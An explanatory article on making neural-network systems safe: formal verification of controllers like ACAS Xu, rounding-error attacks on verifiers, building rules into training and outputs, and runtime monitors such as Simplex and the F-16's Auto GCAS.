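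The counterexamples were also useful. One exposed an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers expected to fix it by retraining. In addition, 35 of 36 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The rule was stricter than necessary, and the researchers accepted the violations because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory.

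### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers, has been held annually since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest results. Thirteen tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time.

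The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six of the 24 sets in the main track.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording keeps the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties of 2017 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
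| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The number of units that can switch on or off within the region of inputs being checked matters more, and in a small enough region most units stay fixed. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image.

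The traffic-sign results are more worrying for the safety of self-driving cars. The most accurate of these networks correctly identifies 96 percent of the signs in a German test set. But on 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that a network misclassified, and no tool proved any property.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The ones in the competition are tiny and classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. I would treat that result with caution because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. False proofs are also hard to detect in this set because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed problems with easily found counterexamples.

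Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. For each network, the competition's organisers compare ordinary accuracy with certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change would alter the label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network trained this way had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 percent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent. Each colour of each pixel could change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent.

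These methods are still far from working on full-size language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every text in the region it is checking. It concludes that engineers need regions with more structure, such as the set of texts that follow a formal grammar. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in only the first two layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and those bounds don't restrict the model's final output.

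### What a proof covers

Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most δ. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in a slightly darker coat, a proof of local robustness would rule out a missed detection if the network detected her in the original image and the darker coat changed no pixel value by more than δ. A robust network that missed her in the original would also miss her in every image within δ of it.

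The result also depends on the input. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one of them, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.025 would alter the advisory, but it found a change of up to 0.05 that did. Global robustness requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. To prove it, a verifier must compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and must search more than a small region. Katz and colleagues proved global robustness only for small networks.

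A small change in the world can cause a large change in pixel values. If the camera moves slightly, a pixel on the edge of a dark coat may show a bright wall instead. One set of competition problems therefore deals with camera movement directly, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in that set. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves almost half a metre between consecutive frames of a typical video.

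Ideally, we would prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is ahead. That would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and we could use such a definition instead of the network. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, so "close and directly ahead" is easy to express. Its proofs rely on the sensors having measured those quantities correctly.

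One way around this is to use a second network to generate the images. In one set of problems described by Ladner and colleagues, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. I think this is an improvement over small pixel changes, since people can understand what the input region represents. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never learned to draw a vehicle in fog.

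Proving that a network makes the right decision at one moment also does not prove that the whole journey will be safe. Even if ACAS Xu always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left, the two could still collide, depending on how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other one does. To prove that no collision occurs, a verifier needs a model of the motion as well as the network. Researchers have done this for small systems. In the drone problems, a second small network models the physics of flight, so the results apply to a real drone only as far as that network predicts its motion correctly.

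Corsi and colleagues point out that a verifier can show that an agent is unsafe but doesn't supply a safer action. When verification fails, engineers can retrain the network and verify it again, restrict it to the regions where the proof succeeded, or add a safeguard outside the network.

### Proofs about a different calculation

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but the computer in a car rounds after each operation. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch in 2017. Their verifier, Reluplex, also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they could not guarantee that it was sound.

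*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof of robustness. Jia and Rinard started with an image on which the network had been verified as robust, and dimmed it until the network only just passed verification. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a mistake, and added random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels until rounding errors made the network give the wrong answer. They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of running the network. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least eight for each way of running the network.

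These images lie at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so a car would be unlikely to meet one by chance, but an attacker could search for them. Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, to leave a safety margin, does not provide a guarantee, because a network can be designed to magnify rounding errors by any amount.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) takes that idea further, with networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their answers on a particular type of system. The method relies on rounding. In one common number format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while in a more precise format it comes to 1. Someone can hide a calculation like this in a network and use the result to change the network's behavior depending on the computer running it. These networks misled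 every verifier tested. Verifying them with exact arithmetic would not help, because the computer that runs them does not use exact arithmetic. This matters most to a company that buys a trained network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

The proof therefore has to describe the calculation that the deployed system performs. Repeatable software slows down language models, but it makes this proof easier because it fixes the order of additions, so the verifier has only one order to consider. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a more thorough approach, in which researchers write the network as an ordinary program, usually in C, and verify the program, because the standard file formats for networks don't contain enough detail.

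Another option is to change the network's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting its values to multiples of a fixed step, large enough that rounding can remove any numerical error. The deployed network and the verifier then compute the same values. Szász and colleagues also see fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising route to proofs that hold in practice. For a small controller like ACAS Xu, I think changing the arithmetic is more attractive than modeling every detail of a graphics processor.

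Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. One tool gave 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, even though its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A tool that makes no errors in the competition could still contain bugs. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to write out its proofs in full, so that a separate program can check them and nobody has to trust the verifier.

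## What changes when rules are built into training or outputs?

Developers can penalize rule violations during training or enforce the rule on every output, instead of checking it after training. Penalties often make violations rarer. Enforcement eliminates them if the software calculates exactly, but outputs that follow the rule can still be wrong.

### A traffic light that is red and green

Suppose a network processes a picture of a traffic light and assigns separate probabilities of 0.7 to red, 0.2 to amber and 0.6 to green. If the software reports every colour with a probability above 0.5, it reports both red and green, breaking the rule that exactly one colour is lit.

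If we treat the three probabilities as independent, these combinations satisfy the rule:

- red only: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224
- amber only: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024
- green only: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144

They add up to 0.392, the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, here −ln 0.392 ≈ 0.94. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a training penalty with a weight that developers choose. If training lowers the probability of green from 0.6 to 0.3, the probability of satisfying the rule rises to 0.506 and the loss falls to 0.68. Some other penalties change when someone rewrites a rule in an equivalent form, but semantic loss stays the same because the rule still allows the same combinations.

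The loss is zero whenever the network gives one colour a probability of 1 and every other colour 0, even if it picks the wrong colour. This makes it useful for unlabelled images, because it pushes the network towards a single answer. Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It reached 98.4 percent accuracy, compared with 78.5 percent for a network that used only the labelled images. When every image had a label, the loss made almost no difference.

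To enforce the rule, the software conditions on it by discarding the five combinations that break it and dividing the other three probabilities by 0.392. This gives about 0.57 for red, 0.06 for amber and 0.37 for green. The software can no longer report two colours at once. It now reports red, which obeys the rule but is wrong if the light is actually green.

Conditioning can also hide a warning. Suppose mud covers the lens and the network gives 0.02 for red, 0.02 for amber and 0.03 for green. The probability of satisfying the rule is only 0.07, but after conditioning, green is the most likely colour, with a probability of 0.43. A careful design would pass the 0.07 to the rest of the car's software as a sign that something is wrong, or add a label for "can't tell".

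### Putting the rule in the last layer

A semantic probabilistic layer does this conditioning inside the network. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer with two parts. One assigns a probability to every combination of labels, and the other equals 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The layer multiplies the two and divides by the sum of these products over all combinations. It doesn't have to treat the labels as independent, and because it is present during training, the network learns to choose among valid answers.

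Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with semantic loss on three tasks. In the first, a network finds the shortest path through a small grid with some connections missing. In the second, it predicts how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. In the third, it finds the lowest-weight route across a map from the video game Warcraft II.

| Task | Method | Valid outputs | Entirely correct | Individual labels correct |
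|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Plain network | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| | Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| | Layer | 100% | 37.6% | 88.5% |
| Sushi ranking | Plain network | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| | Semantic loss | 69.8% | 15.0% | 72.4% |
| | Layer | 100% | 20.8% | 72.4% |
| Warcraft route | Plain network | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| | Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| | Layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

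On the grid, the plain network gets most labels right but almost never produces a valid path, because a single missing connection breaks the path. Semantic loss helps a lot on the grid but only a little on the Warcraft maps. Its effect also varies between experiments. Xu and colleagues had originally reported 69.9 percent valid paths and 55.3 percent valid rankings on the first two tasks. The layer's outputs are always 100 percent valid because its construction guarantees it, but more than six in ten of its grid paths are still not the right path.

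### Rules on real driving footage

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, tested penalties and enforcement on 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. A network labels each road user and traffic light in a frame, using 41 possible labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 rules, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time" and "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". They left out rules like "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because pedestrians break them. The 243 rules allow only about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

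The researchers trained six networks without the rules, and more than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule at every threshold they used for reporting a label. Many of these violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions. A prediction with no labels breaks two rules, one of which requires every box to contain some kind of road user or light, and most predictions broke about two. But all six networks sometimes labeled a light as both red and green.

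Training penalties, which here used fuzzy logic instead of semantic loss, did not significantly reduce rule violations, but they did improve detection for most networks.

The researchers enforced the rules with a solver that finds the allowed combination with the fewest changed labels. In the traffic-light example, removing either red or green repairs the prediction with one change, so this method does not favour red, the more probable colour. A weighted version accounts for the network's confidence and its past accuracy on each label. If the network has been equally accurate on both colours, removing red carries a larger penalty than removing green (0.7 against 0.6), so the solver keeps red.

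The table averages the detection scores of the six networks. The score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Method | Average score | Can outputs break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.57 | Yes |
| Best penalty | 30.25 | Yes |
| Repair with fewest changes | 29.30 | No |
| Weighted repair | 29.64 | No |
| Best penalty and weighted repair | 30.35 | No |

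Repair with the fewest changes lowered every network's score. Weighted repair did not lower any network's score, but its gain was tiny, and the researchers reported only the best of several thresholds for each network, which makes small gains look better than they are. The more useful findings are that full compliance with the rules did not reduce accuracy and that a penalty and a repair step work well together.

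### Repairing outputs well

The same research group later built the repair into a network layer called CCN+. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that creates such layers from a text file of rules. Developers can attach a layer to a finished network or include it in training. The ROAD-R detection score rose from 28.8 to 30.3 with the layer included in training.

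One of the package's examples shows how easily a rule file can leave a gap. It has four labels (traffic light, red, yellow, green) and four rules, which together require that a traffic light has exactly one colour. But every rule applies only when the "traffic light" label is present. If a light is labelled both red and green, a repair step could satisfy all four rules by deleting "traffic light" and keeping both colours.

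In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) compared repair methods on artificial tasks whose rules they could tighten by adding more conditions per label. They measured how often the whole output was correct.

| Method | Violations, moderate rules | Accuracy change, moderate rules | Violations, tight rules | Accuracy change, tight rules |
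|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.5% | – | 4.0% | – |
| CCN+ | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Exact repair by a solver | 0 | +3.9 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Sequence model | 1.1% | +7.5 | 0.00% | +3.1 |

CCN+ corrects labels with a quick approximate procedure instead of searching for the nearest valid answer, which probably explains why exact repair did better. The changes for CCN+ are also not much larger than the measurement uncertainty. The most accurate method was a sequence model that was not given the rules. It chooses each label based partly on those it has already chosen, so it learned from the examples which labels go together. Its 0.00 percent violation rate is a test result, so it provides little information about violations too rare to appear in the test. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding exact repair to the sequence model, which would guarantee that its outputs follow the rules.

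Exact repair with the fewest changes improved accuracy here but lowered the scores in the ROAD-R experiment. Much of the difference comes from how the two experiments score outputs. Accuracy here counts only fully correct outputs. Every correct answer obeys the rules, so repair changes only outputs that were already wrong and can't lower accuracy. The ROAD-R score gives credit for individual labels, so a repair that removes a correct label lowers the score.

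Repair also helped less as the networks improved. Exact repair added 6.1 percentage points of accuracy with 400 training examples and 1.7 with 16,000. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) similarly finds that, when language models write programs, rules matching the target language help small models more than large ones. Better networks weaken the argument that rules improve accuracy, but they don't guarantee that outputs follow the rules.

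### Rules about positions

Many safety rules concern continuous quantities such as position and speed. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds, and 20 percent of the probability falls inside a building. A probabilistic algebraic layer sets the probability there to zero and divides the rest by 0.8. To find the 0.8, the software has to integrate the predicted probability density over every permitted position on the map.

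*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) makes this practical by expressing the probabilities as polynomials and cutting the permitted area into triangles, because polynomials have exact integrals over triangles. The software works out a formula for the total once, before training, and reuses it for every example. The rules must be combinations of linear inequalities, so the edges of obstacles must be straight. The computation also grows quickly with the number of quantities the network predicts together.

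They tested the layer on aerial videos of people, cyclists and cars on the Stanford University campus, after marking the areas where nobody could go. Given part of a path, a standard network put 14 to 21 percent of its probability in forbidden areas on average, and up to 70 percent on some paths, while the layer put none there. The layer also fitted the real paths better. In one scene, the geometric mean of the probability density it gave to the true positions was about 1.75 times that of the standard network.

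A rule like this is safer when applied to a car's own planned position than to a pedestrian's predicted position. If a pedestrian climbs over a wall into a "forbidden" area, the layer will have given that outcome zero probability, and a car that relied on the prediction would have no reason to slow down. Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided this mistake by leaving out the rule about crossings.

### Rules about text

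A language model can obey a grammar, such as the rules for valid database queries, through constrained decoding. After each token, a program called a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that could come next in some valid text. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this works with any model that generates one token at a time, provided the software can see the token probabilities. Text that the model finishes is always valid, but text cut off by a length limit may stop halfway through a statement.

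This masking checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one, so it differs from conditioning on the rule. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five-digit strings of 0s and 1s. The grammar allows any string that begins with 1, but only 00000 if the string begins with 0, which makes 17 valid strings. If a model assigns every string the same probability, conditioning on the grammar gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and can then add only 0s, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

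The same effect can change which traffic-light colour is most likely. Suppose the software sets red first, then amber, then green, and masks any choice that would break the rule. Red then has a probability of 0.70, amber 0.06 and green 0.24. In the order green, amber, red, the probabilities are 0.60 for green, 0.08 for amber and 0.32 for red. Both orders always give exactly one colour, but the most likely colour depends on the order, which is an arbitrary choice by the programmer. Exact conditioning gives red a probability of 0.57 in either order.

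To correct the distortion, the software needs the probability that the model will complete a valid text after each possible token. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes exact calculation as generally impractical because it involves every valid continuation. Some methods draw many samples instead, and the one that Özgü and colleagues tested ran up to 20 times slower than masking. They trained a small model to estimate the probabilities from the parser's state and the next token, and this method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Its output distribution was four to five times closer to exact conditioning by a standard measure, averaged over the grammars they tested. Errors in the estimates can't produce invalid text, because the software adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the mask allows.

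### Why exact enforcement can be hard

The calculation that gave 0.392 used weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy a rule. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added label, from eight for three labels to 2.2 trillion for 41. Marra and colleagues note that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

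Many useful rules are much easier than the worst case. For "exactly one colour", the software can go through the labels in order and keep two running totals:

| After considering | No colour so far | Exactly one so far |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Amber | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| Green | 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 | 0.62 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.392 |

With 41 labels, this takes 41 short steps. Programs called compilers find such shortcuts automatically. They turn a rule into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. Xu and colleagues use circuits to calculate semantic loss, and Ahmed and colleagues use them in their layer. Calculating the total takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but for some rules the circuit grows exponentially and the compiler runs out of time or memory. In Buleshnyi and colleagues'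 experiments with continuous outputs, one layer needed a similar preparation step, which timed out once the rules became moderately tight.

Repair avoids the counting problem because it needs only one valid answer, not the total probability of all of them. Finding the nearest valid answer is still NP-hard, but Giunchiglia and colleagues' solver took only about a millisecond per prediction with 243 rules. That is fast enough for many uses, but a car with a strict deadline for each decision would also need a limit on the longest running time, which a typical time doesn't provide. Rules about sequences of actions are harder because the number of combinations grows with every step the software looks ahead.

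### What approximate methods give up

Developers can approximate the total probability while training a network and still enforce the rule exactly afterwards. Marra and colleagues describe protein-design software that replaces the full calculation with many small local ones during training, then uses an exact solver for each prediction. A poor approximation makes such a network less accurate, but can't make the final output invalid.

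Approximation at the output is riskier, and how much of the guarantee is lost depends on the method. Some algorithms provide certified bounds that tighten the longer they run. In the traffic-light example, suppose an algorithm has examined only "red only" (0.224, allowed) and "red and green" (0.336, forbidden). The probability of satisfying the rule must then lie between 0.224 and 0.664. A developer who needs at least 0.2 can stop there, while one who needs 0.5 has to continue. Random sampling gives an estimate without certified bounds. Marra and colleagues also describe neural networks that learn to approximate the calculation. These are fast, but someone has to check the quality of their answers for each task and kind of data.

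In *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026) promise "guaranteed constraint satisfaction" for predictions about materials and molecules, but report that 99.2 percent of predictions satisfy the rules. One likely reason is that their software replaces curved limits with straight-line approximations before it moves a prediction to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the square of an output must not exceed 1 and the network predicts 2. At 2, the straight-line approximation to the rule is 3 + 4(y − 2) ≤ 0, which permits any value up to 1.25. The software therefore moves the prediction to 1.25, which still breaks the rule because its square is about 1.56. A final check against the original rule would catch this, but the system would then need a safe fallback.

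## How does a monitor keep an unverified controller within limits?

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller run a vehicle and overrides it just before a violation becomes unavoidable. This primary controller handles ordinary driving or flying and can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. A monitor reads the vehicle's state and the primary controller's proposed command. A backup controller always has a simple safe command ready, such as full braking, and a switch selects which command reaches the brakes, engine and steering. If the primary controller is a neural network, the monitor, backup controller and switch form the rule layer.

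This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to test new control software on safety-critical machines and to upgrade software while it was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for neurosymbolic systems because realistic learned controllers cannot yet be fully verified.

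### Acceptable states and safe states

Suppose a car must never touch a wall. The car obeys this rule until it hits the wall, even when no command can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading straight for it at 100 miles per hour.

The safe set contains only the states from which the car can still stop in time. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second, the car needs 25 metres. It is in the safe set at 30 metres from the wall and outside it at 20 metres, although both states are acceptable. A monitor that intervened only in unacceptable states would not act until the car had hit the wall.

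The safe set also depends on the backup controller. If the backup brakes at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the monitor has to take over much earlier.

### Why the primary controller can be anything

Suppose the monitor checks the car ten times a second. Each time, it predicts where the proposed command would take the car by the next check. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the backup command.

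For example, the car is 26 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the network outputs a command to hold that speed. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 24 metres away and would need 25 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the car brakes fully. At the next check, the car is 24.04 metres from the wall at 19.2 m/s and needs 23.04 metres to stop. It still has 1 metre to spare, the same as before it braked.

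The guarantee follows by induction. The car starts in the safe set. If the monitor accepts a command, it has already checked that the next state is in the set. If it rejects the command, full braking keeps the car in the set. Either way, the car is in the safe set at the next check, where the same argument applies.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network chose its command. Developers could retrain the network, or replace it with a random number generator, and the car still wouldn't hit the wall. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog call such a monitor a "deterministic safety net" around an untrusted system. F3269-17 is an industry standard for this architecture.

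The network must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Neural networks usually run on large, general-purpose software with many openings for attackers. Nesti and colleagues divide one chip into two isolated parts. The network runs under Linux in one, while the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors are in the other. An attacker who takes over the Linux part can send bad commands, but the monitor still checks them. The researchers tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that switching to the backup prevented failures caused by the learned controllers.

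One formula describes the safe set for a car approaching a wall, but nobody has such a formula for an aircraft flying among mountains. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks that the manoeuvre never passes through an unacceptable state and that it ends in one where the vehicle can safely stay, such as parked or circling at a safe height.

This approach allows even the backup controller to be unverified. The monitor stores the last escape manoeuvre that passed the simulation, and the vehicle follows it if the backup controller fails to find a new one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a neural network could therefore plan the escapes, provided the simulation and the check are trustworthy.

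### Switching or correcting

A Simplex switch selects between two commands, so it can jump from full acceleration to full braking and back. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this chatter can wear out machinery and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is to keep the backup controller in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition.

Another is to replace the switch with a filter that changes each command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number calculated from the vehicle's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the car and the wall, the spare distance works well:

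h = d − v²/16

Here d is the distance to the wall in metres, and v²/16 is the stopping distance when braking at 8 m/s². The filter allows only commands that keep h from shrinking faster than αh, where α is a constant the designers choose. This limit approaches zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/8). With α equal to 1 per second, the filter therefore requires u ≤ 8(h/v − 1). The table compares the two methods for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

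| Distance to wall | Spare distance | Simplex switch | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | Allows any command | Allows acceleration up to 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | Allows any ordinary command | Forbids acceleration |
| 35 m | 10 m | Allows any ordinary command | Requires braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Requires braking at 8 m/s² |

At 35 metres, the filter changes a command to hold speed into moderate braking but does not change a command to brake at 5 m/s². Its corrections are gentler than the switch's but start sooner. If the network keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter starts braking at 45 metres and the switch at about 27. Designers can delay the filter's braking by raising α. With α equal to 4, the filter starts braking at 30 metres and then has to brake harder.

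Designers must also ensure that at least one command always satisfies the filter. Full braking always satisfies it here, because it leaves the spare distance unchanged. For more complicated vehicles, finding a suitable barrier function is the hard part, and the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution.

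The Robotarium is a laboratory where people anywhere can run their own programs on a group of small robots. Its staff can't verify every program, so a barrier filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

Researchers disagree on whether filters run more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chatter, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter as a drawback of filters. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex, but note that it gives the primary controller only as much freedom as engineers can prove the backup controller can handle. Their system therefore has several backup controllers and determines during operation which states each can recover from.

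### What worst-case assumptions cost

A wall stays still, but a car in front can brake without warning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules for this and other traffic situations called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The authors work at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. One of their rules specifies how far a car must stay behind another:

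gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the calculation is:

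- The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes, and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.
- The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², it needs only 36.75 metres to stop after responding, and the required gap falls to 22 metres. The table also shows how many cars could use a lane each hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

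| Front car brakes at most | Rear car brakes at least | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 10 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 27.0 m | 2,250 |
| Stops instantly | 6 m/s² | 47.0 m | 1,380 |

If the monitor assumes the weaker brakes, the lane's capacity falls by about 40 percent. But assuming stronger brakes is dangerous if the car can't stop that quickly. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², a car keeping a gap of 22 metres will, in the worst case, hit the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h, even though the monitor has applied its formula correctly.

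The last row shows the most cautious assumption about the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because it treats every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for ice, snow and wet roads. This seems right, because mathematics alone can't settle the trade-off between road capacity and crash risk.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its response time, at the assumed rate or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than assumed or drive backwards. The monitor stays simple in heavy traffic because it calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest one.

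### The F-16 that saved its pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot was flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona when he passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

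Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human as the primary controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes over. On the F-16, it always performs the same recovery, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

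Hook and Skoog write that the research began in the mid-1980s and was completed in 2011. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and it saved two pilots within four months. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

In June 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives the same totals in *Auto GCAS* and specifies that all 12 aircraft were F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the count.

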